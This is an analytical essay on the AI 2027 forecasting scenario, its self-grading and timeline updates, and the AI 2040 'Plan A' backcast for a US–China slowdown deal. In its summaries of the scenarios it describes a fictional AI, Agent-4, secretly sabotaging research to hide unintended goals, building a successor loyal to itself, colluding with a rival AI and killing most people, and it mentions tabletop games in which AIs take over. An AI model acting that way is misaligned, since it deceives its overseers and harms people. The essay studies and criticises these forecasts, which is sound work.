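| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

By September, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, has goals that nobody intended and is secretly sabotaging research that might expose them. A whistleblower leaks a memo about it. The story splits when a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

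In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of people, and the successor soon advises most of the American government. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other that both governments take for a peace treaty. In mid-2030, the AI that results from this deal kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. These lead to a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. By about 2030 an AI-assisted coup has brought elections to China, the United States dominates a world government, and people are settling the solar system.

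### How the authors wrote it

The authors began at the present and wrote the story up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. According to the original preface, they threw this version away and started again many times. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the story, and more than 100 people gave feedback. The authors also wrote research supplements on topics such as computing power, security and the goals AIs might develop. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text in a more engaging style.

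Working forwards helps prevent designers from choosing the crisis they want and building the story back from it, and AI 2027's authors report that they weren't aiming for any particular ending. But it tends to produce too few surprises, so Intelligence Rising asks players to take some unlikely actions. If a story has twenty turning points and its authors always choose the likelier outcome, with a 60% chance each time, about eight would go the other way in a real history.

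AI 2027's authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible. They added the slowdown ending because they "wanted to also depict a more hopeful way things could end", and wrote it by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, starting from the same vote. So the race ending is a forecast, while the slowdown ending is closer to a conditional forecast whose condition they chose because they liked it. They explain this in a box just before the split, adding that they don't endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they do think slowing down is better than racing. But on the website they invite readers to "Choose Your Ending", which makes the two endings look equivalent.

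### The most likely year and the middle year

Many readers assumed that the authors expected all this to happen in 2027. In fact 2027 was the mode of their forecasts, meaning the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance, were later. An invented forecast shows how the two can differ:

| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
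| Chance | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 40% |

If no later year has more than a 5% chance, the mode is 2027. The chance of arrival is 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029. Someone with this forecast could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 80% chance that arrival won't happen that year.

Forecasts of when a new technology will arrive often have a long tail of late dates, because the technology can't arrive before today but could take decades. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, another author, gave a 10% chance that AI able to replace a company's programmers would arrive by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

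When the scenario came out, Alexander explained the choice of year in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began but had since moved to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the most likely year and changing it would have been a nuisance. Other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four in five of the futures they considered would be slower.

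That explanation is clear, but it was on a blog, and the main site kept the title "AI 2027". On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", in which they gave 2027 as the mode and mentioned the later medians. A story has to be set in a particular year, and the mode is a reasonable choice, but the authors could have prevented much of the confusion by printing the table of chances under the title.

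### Grading the first year

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. They put the overall pace at roughly 65% of what they had predicted and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

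| What they checked | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on the software test would rise 13 points from 72%. The score rose 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted pace.

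The overall figure depends heavily on how they combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged over categories to stop these from dominating, and got 58% to 66%. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. To their credit, they led with the category average, even though it gave the lowest result.

Their lowest score, 17%, was for "uplift", which measures how much AI speeds up AI research itself. Replying on Second Thoughts, a blog that examined the grading, one of the scenario's authors said the score was so low mostly because they had changed their minds about where uplift stood at the start. In an invented example, they predict a rise from 1.3 to 1.6 times normal speed, then decide that the true figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.35 at the end. Measured from the predicted start, uplift has risen by 0.05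 of the expected 0.3, or 17%. Measured from the true start, it has risen by 0.25, or 83% of the expected amount. The prediction was too high either way, but the first calculation makes progress look much slower than it was.

The grading of the other predictions is looser. The authors admit that one passage was already true when they wrote it. They also wrote that companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader commented that they never defined the word.

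Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The scenario's most visible miss was therefore common, and its revenue forecast was better than most. No outsider seems to have regraded the whole scenario, so the overall score still comes from the people who wrote it.

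In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) regraded the forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% as their working figure. Progress may have sped up relative to the scenario, but they had also removed older predictions, including those for a software test, which had done badly, and some about computing power, which had been mostly on pace. The earlier 65% and the new 75% therefore aren't directly comparable.

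The AI Futures Project also found a clear miss in the story's political predictions. In the story, China's leader nationalises AI research in mid-2026 and gathers the country's best researchers in one project, but the group concludes that this probably hasn't happened. Their largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, though they suspect they picked a poor survey to measure it.

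A "pace of progress" only makes sense if events are following the same route as the story. Measures such as revenue can grow at 75% of the expected speed, but a percentage means little for a decision that China's government may never make.

### The forecasts move later, then sooner

The authors have continued to publish forecasts. The table shows the two main forecasters' median forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives both the April figures and the earlier ones.

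| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December dates were later than their dates at publication, when Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, a similar but slightly harder milestone, was 2030. Progress in 2025 had been slower than they expected. In April they moved the dates earlier, mainly because AI systems were completing longer programming tasks.

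The largest change came in November. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. METR estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. That implies that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by

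$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is five months ahead of the story. They all now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

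In August the authors judged reality to be behind the story, and in November they judged it to be ahead. The August figure averaged many measures, while the November one concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research, which is close to the measure on which they had scored 17% in February. That speedup may have jumped since then, but it is also very hard to measure, and METR called its 80% a guess. Readers should probably trust the direction of the November update more than the "five months".

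The update also shows how wrong the authors' model had been. In August, three methods of estimating when the automated coder would arrive had given similar answers, which the authors took as a reason for more confidence. But even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. All three methods relied on guesses by the same few people, so their agreement was weak evidence, as it would be on a Delphi panel whose members share the same assumptions.

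AI 2027 did not make clear whether it was a forecast of what would happen or of what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, which matters to anyone who wants to score it. In August its authors admitted this, and that some of them had assumed the first and some the second. All their dates are now explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. That is an improvement, but a reader in 2025 couldn't have known which kind of forecast it was.

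Other people changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year. The round-up also covers the many sceptics. One critic had already published rival forecasts for the end of 2027 in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, including that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". That forecast already looks doubtful if METR is roughly right.

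### The criticism of the timelines model

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model behind the story's dates. The model uses METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI can usually complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon had been doubling every few months. In one version of the model, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before.

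Suppose that the first doubling takes four months. The time needed for $n$ doublings is then

$$4(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 40(1 - 0.9^n)$$

This never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings are needed, so the time horizon becomes infinite within 40 months. The starting point also hardly matters. The table shows how many months it takes to reach tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, from two very different starts:

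| | Starting at 1 hour | Starting at 3.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes four months | 44 | 84 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 27 | 36 |

Starting a thousand times lower delays the predicted date by more than three years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only about eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. A forecaster who assumes faster doublings would therefore predict rapid automation almost regardless of what AI can do today, and the prediction would depend mostly on the assumed 10% reduction in each doubling time.

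The assumption is defensible, because an AI that could finish a task of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. But nobody has much evidence about how quickly the doubling times should shrink. The forecasters now list this disagreement among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because it can lead to vastly different dates. Since August they have given more weight to other methods.

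titotal also complained that a graph the authors had circulated didn't match their model. They have corrected both. In July 2025 they announced changes that moved the model's median back by a year and a half. In December they replaced the graph and acknowledged a mistake in the original curve. The error even affected their grading: AI time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph, but at 104% of the pace on a curve that really came from the model.

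The critique weakens the model more than the story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so the dates seem to have come mainly from Kokotajlo's judgement. Lifland hadn't fully trusted the model either, and preferred 2030 to its output of December 2028. The model's faults therefore don't refute the dates, but the model supported them less than its equations and graphs suggested.

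### Detail, and the charge of encouraging a race

Critics also object that a story this vivid will persuade people for the wrong reasons. Lifland accepts the basic point but thinks detailed hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. The authors wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. The detail also had a practical benefit, because nobody could have graded a vague story. But that benefit justifies the revenue figures and test scores much better than the 6–4 vote, which makes the scene more convincing but could hardly help anyone check a forecast.

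The authors offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which could help readers keep other futures in mind. But a rival story with an unfamiliar title and no famous blogger involved will probably not do this as well.

Some critics make the more serious charge that the story encourages the race it warns about. The authors can reply that in the story, racing leads to human extinction. When they later published *AI 2040*, they also called for an international deal "to avoid a dangerous race to superintelligence", as Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports.

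The slowdown ending gives the critics a better case. In it, OpenBrain pauses for a few months, loses its lead, and takes over its American rivals' computing power. The president then rejects a compromise with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose". The two countries later sign a treaty, but the American AI gets most of the resources in space and China's government falls. AI 2027 fairly notes that its authors don't endorse many of these choices, but readers will remember the happy ending more easily than the disclaimer. An American official could easily conclude that the best plan is a short pause for safety followed by a race.

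In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance worried that China might not pause too. He may well have thought the same before reading the scenario, and there is no clear case of a government changing a policy because of it.

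AI 2027 has had a visible effect on public debate. Within two weeks of its release, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to lawyers and policy specialists as a report that had already attracted a lot of attention. By November 2026, a change in its authors' forecasts was news in China. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published in the defence press that month, also covered experts' shortening timelines. This much attention makes it more important that readers understand the dates, because a forecast can change the outcome if influential people act on it.

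### What 2026 Looks Like

People took the scenario seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written one before. In August 2021 he published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which went through the coming years one at a time. He had meant to continue to human-level AI and beyond but "chickened out", according to the launch note for AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*.

The authors credit the post with four successes, all forecast more than a year before ChatGPT came out: AI that reasons step by step, the use of more computing power when answering a question, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander lists two errors of timing. The post forecast the export controls for mid-2024 and human-level AI play at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, but both came in late 2022. The post also predicted that AI propaganda would become powerful, though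 Second Thoughts notes that one of the *AI 2027* authors has since acknowledged that it "hasn't been as effective as feared".

This is an impressive record for 2021, when few people were making such specific forecasts. But the people citing it chose the examples, and the post gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Many people have written about AI's future, and readers hear most about the one who did well. The best-known successes are also mostly technical, so they give good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously on where AI research is going, but less reason to trust *AI 2027* on what a president or a superintelligence would do.

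### Does the story mix likelihood with preference?

Fear may have shifted the probabilities in AI 2027, although there is some evidence against it. The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, which made their warning less urgent, and brought them forward when the evidence changed. They also worked out many of the August inputs without looking at the results. But they concede that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", and Lifland had looked at one set of results before choosing some of the numbers. Kokotajlo reacted to the November forecast with fear, sadness and anger, so it was clearly not wishful thinking. Fear could still have affected the estimates, and only a longer record of scored forecasts could show whether it did.

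The authors seem to have believed that the race ending was the most plausible one, and they labelled the hopeful ending as something different. There is little sign that they chose a story for its effect and presented it as a forecast, though the year is a partial exception. By publication, even the lead author's median had moved past 2027, and the authors knew this when they put the date in the title.

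The main criticism of the story is that readers can easily mistake an exploration for a forecast. Through the end of 2026, the authors mostly extend measured trends. After that, they warn that their uncertainty "increases substantially" and that the progress they describe for 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster. By the story's October 2027, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. These warnings appear in boxes beside the text, while the story continues in the same confident present tense, so the AI's secret negotiations in 2028 sound as certain as the revenue figures for 2025.

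The November update is shorter and in some ways clearer, because it gives probabilities and states its main condition. It also calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. That advice depends on further judgements, such as how likely a superhuman AI researcher is to have dangerous goals, which can't be settled by forecasting when one will arrive. If companies or governments slow AI down, the condition fails and nobody will be able to score the forecast for 2027.

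## Backcasting and AI 2040: starting from the future one wants

The AI Futures Project wrote the main ending of *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would probably happen next. For *AI 2040*, it decided what it wanted to happen and looked for a way to get there. Planners call this backcasting, and they have used it for half a century, mostly in energy and environmental policy.

### Lovins's two paths

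In October 1976 the energy analyst Amory Lovins published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that compared two futures for American energy. On the "hard path", which most officials and energy companies expected, the country would keep building large coal and nuclear power stations. Its energy use would rise from about 72 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) in 1975 to roughly 160 in 2000. On the "soft path", the country would waste less energy and move gradually to renewable sources. Energy use would peak at a little under 100 quads around 2000 and then fall, and by 2025 nearly all of it would be renewable.

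Lovins argued that the soft path was possible and desirable, not that the country would take it. People still praise it as a forecast because Americans used about 99 quads of energy in 2000, close to the soft path's figure. The rest of the path fits less well. It has renewables supplying about a third of the energy in 2000, but they supplied about 6% that year and still supply only about a tenth. Total energy use has also stayed near its 2000 level instead of falling.

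The total was therefore right partly for other reasons, such as the oil shocks and the decline of heavy industry. But the figures support Lovins's claim that the American economy could grow with far less energy than many supporters of the hard path thought necessary. Between 1975 and 2000 the economy more than doubled, while its energy use grew by less than 40%.

### From the goal back to the present

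The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in a 1982 paper on energy policy. Robinson wanted analysts to show what different goals would require, rather than which future was most likely. A second paper in 1990, subtitled "a recipe for people who hate to predict", set out the procedure in detail. In a simplified version, a government that worries about secret AI projects might work like this:

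1. Set the goal. By 2040, inspectors from several countries can see every large training run.
2. Describe the end state. Who owns the data centres, who inspects them, and who pays?
3. Work back. If every large data centre needs a monitoring device by 2037, governments need a treaty by about 2033 and working prototypes by 2030.
4. Test feasibility. Can engineers build a device that the owner can't fool? If not, the government has to change the route or the goal.
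5. Choose policies. The first one here is to pay for prototypes now.

The first step states a preference. The third and fourth make claims about the world, which can be wrong however good the goal is.

In a 1996 essay, the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued that backcasting suits long-term problems that present trends contribute to. A forecast based on those trends can show that things will go badly, but it is unlikely to suggest a solution. Dreborg saw backcasting as a way to discover options rather than to prove anything about them, much as Schelling saw crisis games.

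### Judging a method that doesn't predict

People can check whether a backcast's route is feasible, whether anyone followed it, and whether following it did any good, even though a backcast has no Brier score.

Jaco Quist, Wil Thissen and Philip Vergragt examined the second question in 2011. They returned to three Dutch projects from the 1990s, up to ten years after each had ended. The projects dealt with household food, alternatives to meat, and combining several uses on the same land. In each, companies, researchers, officials and campaigners had imagined a sustainable future together and worked back from it. Quist and colleagues found that such projects can lead to substantial research and new partnerships, but don't do so automatically. The effects they found were mostly in niches.

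That is respectable for a few workshops, but it falls far short of the futures the participants had imagined. The Dutch still eat nearly as much meat as they did then. There was also no comparison group, and people who join a project on meat alternatives might well have worked on them anyway.

The International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050*, published in May 2021, is a backcast that people easily mistake for a forecast. The agency fixed the goal of net-zero emissions from energy by 2050 and worked out what would have to happen first. On its pathway, oil use falls from about 90 million barrels a day in 2020 to 72 million in 2030 and 24 million in 2050, and the world needs no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved.

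Many campaigners and journalists repeated the conclusion about oil fields without the condition that demand had to fall. Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, also ignored the condition, but he did so to dismiss the pathway, which he called a sequel to the film *La La Land*. By 2024 the world was using over 100 million barrels of oil a day. That makes the pathway a poor forecast, but it doesn't show that the pathway was impossible in 2021. Ignoring the condition could cause a shortage if it led companies to stop developing fields while demand stayed high.

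AI Futures Project cites the agency's report as a precedent for *AI 2040*.

### A deal in 2029, superintelligence in 2040

*AI 2040* describes "Plan A", which AI Futures Project calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises what happens next. China accepts because it fears social disruption and what America might do with superintelligence. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country inspects the other's, and all new training stops while engineers install monitoring devices. Most of the world joins within the year.

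Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need time to make it safe. Companies publish almost all their AI research, though customers' conversations stay private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Finally, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each can easily destroy the other's if the deal collapses. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

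In the scenario, AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035, and governments pause again to work on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people intend. In 2040 they start to hand control to AIs and resume progress toward superintelligence. This is slower than a race would be but still fast, with the American economy growing by about 50% in 2032 alone.

The year in the title, 2040, is not quite a target or a forecast. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that superintelligence follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should wait.

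### Did AI 2027 predict disaster?

The AI Futures Project begins *AI 2040* by recalling that *AI 2027* predicted the race between AI companies would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Astral Codex Ten shortens this to "oligarchy or extinction".

The new summary describes the contents of the two endings fairly, since even the slowdown ending leaves a small committee in command of the superintelligence. But it wrongly presents both endings as predicted disasters, when only the race ending was a forecast and the slowdown ending was a hopeful alternative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, still describes the slowdown ending as one where the authors "make things turn out well".

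The change strengthens the case for Plan A by leaving no acceptable future without it. It may also be sincere, since *AI 2040* argues that even if companies keep control of their AIs, a tiny group or a single person could end up ruling the world. It would be more accurate to say that the group thought extinction was the most plausible result, and that even its hopeful ending left a few people with enormous power.

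### A recommendation with a forecast inside

AI Futures Project presents the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation, but says "the *subsequent effects depicted* are predictions". These predictions are therefore conditional on governments adopting the plan.

Its authors have put numbers on both parts. Hamamoto reports a comparison by Eli Lifland, with five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is and Lifland's own estimates of what would follow from trying it in 2029:

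| | Plan A | Near-maximum-speed race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 3–15% | 25–50% |
| Chance of avoiding an AI takeover, if tried | 72% | 25% |
| Chance of a great future, if tried | 42% | 10% |

If Plan A has a 10% chance of happening, the chance that it happens and leads to a great future is $0.10 \times 0.42$, or about 4%. That would be a fatal weakness in a forecast, but it isn't one in a recommendation. Suppose that a campaign raises the chance of Plan A by one percentage point, at the expense of the race. The chance of avoiding a takeover then rises by

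$$0.01 \times (0.72 - 0.25) = 0.0047$$

or about half a percentage point, which is an enormous return on one campaign. The argument depends on the gap between 72% and 25%, much more than on whether adoption is likely. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the race.

Readers often struggle to tell which sentences of the story belong to the recommendation. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo says that readers should treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction, and that he feels "a bit bad" that this wasn't clearer. In his example, the American government pays its citizens out of AI's profits and pays foreigners much less. The group recommends paying both, but the size of the gap is a guess about what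 politicians would accept. Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments in the long run.

AI 2040 also assumes that America keeps choosing well for eleven years after adopting the plan, through at least two more presidential elections. According to Astral Codex Ten, America is wise "by narrative fiat" and "makes only good choices", while other countries have to behave believably. A president deciding whether to sign needs to know what follows from signing alone, and the story doesn't show that.

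The group's own exercises show the difference. 80,000 Hours reports that it has run about ten tabletop games in which the United States and China have already informally agreed to something like Plan A. These went much better on average than its other games. But in about two of them, governments limited computing power without opening up research, and learned little about alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and the AIs took over. In another game the AIs were safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

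The deal in the story may also come too late by the group's own estimates. It comes in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. But in July, Kokotajlo saw an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and the group's November forecasts were earlier still. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had started with American regulation, which could begin sooner and would make an offer to China more credible.

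### What could test the forecast

If governments never adopt Plan A, nobody can score the forecast as a whole. Even if they do, nobody will be able to compare the result with what would have happened without the plan. Some parts of the forecast can be tested earlier.

One is the effect of computing power. Plan A holds back software but lets companies keep building data centres. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, warns that this would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous, because the race would restart with far more computing power. By the group's figures, the world has about 100 times its 2030 computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. Davidson uses the group's estimate that each tenfold increase makes AI research about five times faster. But Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the factor was about three, and the scenario's lead author, Larsen (2026),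 puts it at six in his post *Plan A*, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

Suppose that the climb from automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken a year in 2030. If each tenfold increase multiplies the speed by $s$, then after $k$ such increases it takes $365/s^k$ days:

| Speed-up per tenfold increase | Deal fails in 2033 | Deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
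| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |

A government might manage to react in 41 days, but hardly in seven hours. Companies could narrow the range now by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress.

Kokotajlo answers that the two sides would destroy the new data centres, leaving the world no worse off than without the deal. Davidson doubts that they would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side has a reason not to attack. Under this deal, though, a country that catches its rival cheating has to give up its own data centres too, and in practice most of its economy, since the factories and robots would also have to go. War games with real officials could show how often players choose to make that sacrifice, though they would have less at stake than a real president.

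Verification is easier to test. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars and that a crash programme would take six to 18 months. Astral Codex Ten reports that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Two friendly countries could test that figure by hiding some chips from each other's inspectors. Past treaties are also a rough guide to how long such deals last. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal for barely two years, while Plan A needs eleven years.

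Forecasters can also look for early events that would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts build networks of questions about AI risk, chosen for how much they could learn about one question from the answer to another. For Plan A, a useful question might be whether any government will let foreign inspectors into a large AI data centre before 2029.

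### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains why the group writes a policy as a story. The group wants anyone who proposes an AI policy to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which the policy makes the world better. It considers being unable to do so "a big red flag", but a scenario alone isn't enough, just as submitting a blueprint isn't enough to earn a builder the contract.

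The exercise can expose weaknesses in a plan. Someone who calls for "democratic" AI may find that they have no idea what happens next. Someone who wants to beat China to advanced AI has to say what America does in the year before China catches up. The group also found a problem in its own plan, which had the two countries pause before AI reached the level of a superhuman coder. A robust agreement would need verification technology that mostly didn't exist, so the group added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. This kind of revision is the third step of backcasting, and here it changed the group's real policy priorities too.

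The same example shows that the method can't establish whether a policy would work. The crash programme succeeds in time because the story's writers need it to. A writer who finds a flaw in a policy can fix the policy, but can also change the scenario's world so that the flaw doesn't matter.

The choice of world can also determine the result. To test laws that make AI companies liable for harm, the group places those laws in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain has a possibly treacherous model and a Chinese rival two months behind, and there liability does nothing. But someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could write a world in which liability prevents the worst attack and a treaty with China is irrelevant. The group accepts this and hopes people will then argue about which world is more plausible, but that argument requires probabilities, which a story doesn't supply.

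Scenario scrutiny is good at finding contradictions, but it is a poor way to estimate a policy's chances of success, because a capable writer can probably make almost any policy succeed on paper. AI Futures Project itself warns that imagining a story in detail may make its authors too confident in it.

A plan gets a harder test when someone plays the opponent. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI policy should copy military planners, who assign someone to break the plan. In a war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a Japanese officer playing the Americans ambushed and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know the fleet was coming, and then lost the real battle to a similar ambush. *AI 2040* has had some scrutiny of this kind from the tabletop games and from critics such as Davidson, who commented on a draft. The scenario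 also has branches in which China cheats or regulators approve a dangerous AI.

### Too many unlikely things

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety lab Apollo Research, first thought that "too many low probability things have to go right" for Plan A to work, but then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is and that Plan A was still the best plan available. Mowshowitz, who collected this and many other reactions, replies that every real history contains unlikely events, so a scenario without any would be even less likely.

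That is true, but it answers only part of the objection. Some unlikely event is almost certain to happen, but Plan A depends on particular ones. Kokotajlo names three that seem unlikely: a major deal with China, companies going much slower than they could, and full research transparency, which is probably the least likely. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be less than 3%. The 5–20% that 80,000 Hours reports for something like Plan A makes sense only if the three tend to occur together. They might, since one frightening accident could make all three easier.

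Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's authors, argues that the plan is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation". If so, many imperfect versions would also help, and the plan is more likely to do some good than the scenario is to happen as written. Davidson's objection is important because it challenges this claim with a case in which partial implementation could be worse than none.

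Some other critics quoted by Mowshowitz expect China to refuse any deal that keeps America ahead. Alexander presents the deal as "an enforced tie", but according to Forethought, America still has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two governments put their economies at each other's mercy without any procedure for settling disputes about what is allowed. Kokotajlo expects "a lot of yelling" at first, followed by more formal arrangements. This may be realistic, but it would require a lot of restraint from two countries that can each wreck the other's data centres.

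Several objections concern only the predictions. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even if readers accept the claims about the technology. Mowshowitz also thinks the growth figures are too optimistic, but points out that the plan would still work if growth were slower. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* claims that millions of expert-level AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. This objection is more damaging because, if the commenter is right, the pause itself fails.

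Richard Ngo, who advised the group on drafts, calls the result an "optimistic forecast" in which readers can't tell what the authors want from what they included for realism. Ngo would like a slower handover to AIs, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. Ngo also suggested removing the dates. Mowshowitz replies that critics would have mocked a scenario without dates, and that a story has to choose one path. Both points are reasonable, but the authors can still mark which of the story's choices they like. They have published a supplement that does this, though few readers will open it.

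Larsen wants other people to write prescriptive scenarios. Candidates include an indefinite halt to frontier AI, regulation that starts at home, limits on countries' stocks of AI chips, and a single international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Larsen also asks for versions of Plan A that answer Davidson by limiting computing power, and for plans that are worse but easier to carry out. Readers could then compare how much each plan requires of China or of an American president. But if each writer also creates the world in which their plan is tested, every plan will probably succeed. It would be more revealing if Larsen wrote the world for the indefinite halt and a supporter of the halt wrote the one for Plan A.

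## How to keep likelihood and preference apart

If a supporter of one plan writes the scenario used to test a rival plan, neither writer's preference can determine the result, but this requires two opponents who are willing to take part. Authors and organisers can also take several simpler steps, each aimed at a particular fault, such as a hopeful estimate or a reader mistaking an exploration for a forecast. Only a few of these steps are supported by trials.

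### Label each claim where it stands

Citrini Research called its memo a scenario in the preface, and a headline still turned it into a forecast. Authors can instead label single claims as forecasts, assumptions or recommendations. In the story of the stolen model, that might look like this:

- In 2028 thieves copy an American model and use it against banks in two countries. *Assumption.*
- The two governments open talks within a month. *Forecast: 60%, given the attack.*
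- They cap the size of training runs. *Recommendation. Forecast: 10%, given the talks.*

The cap has two labels because its author both wants it and has a view on whether it will happen. Such labels belong beside the claims rather than in a supplement like *AI 2040*'s.

Labeling statements as forecasts or preferences helps readers more than it helps authors. An author whose 60% estimate reflects wishful thinking will still label it a forecast in good faith, though others can then check it against what happens. Nobody seems to have given people the same scenario with and without labels and asked what they thought its authors expected, so the case for labels rests on argument alone. Their main drawback is some clutter on the page.

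### Ask what people want, and let others give the odds

When several people estimate a probability, the organiser can also ask how much each of them wants the outcome, as a policy Delphi does, and publish how the two answers correlate. Five panellists might answer like this about an AI agreement (the figures are invented):

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
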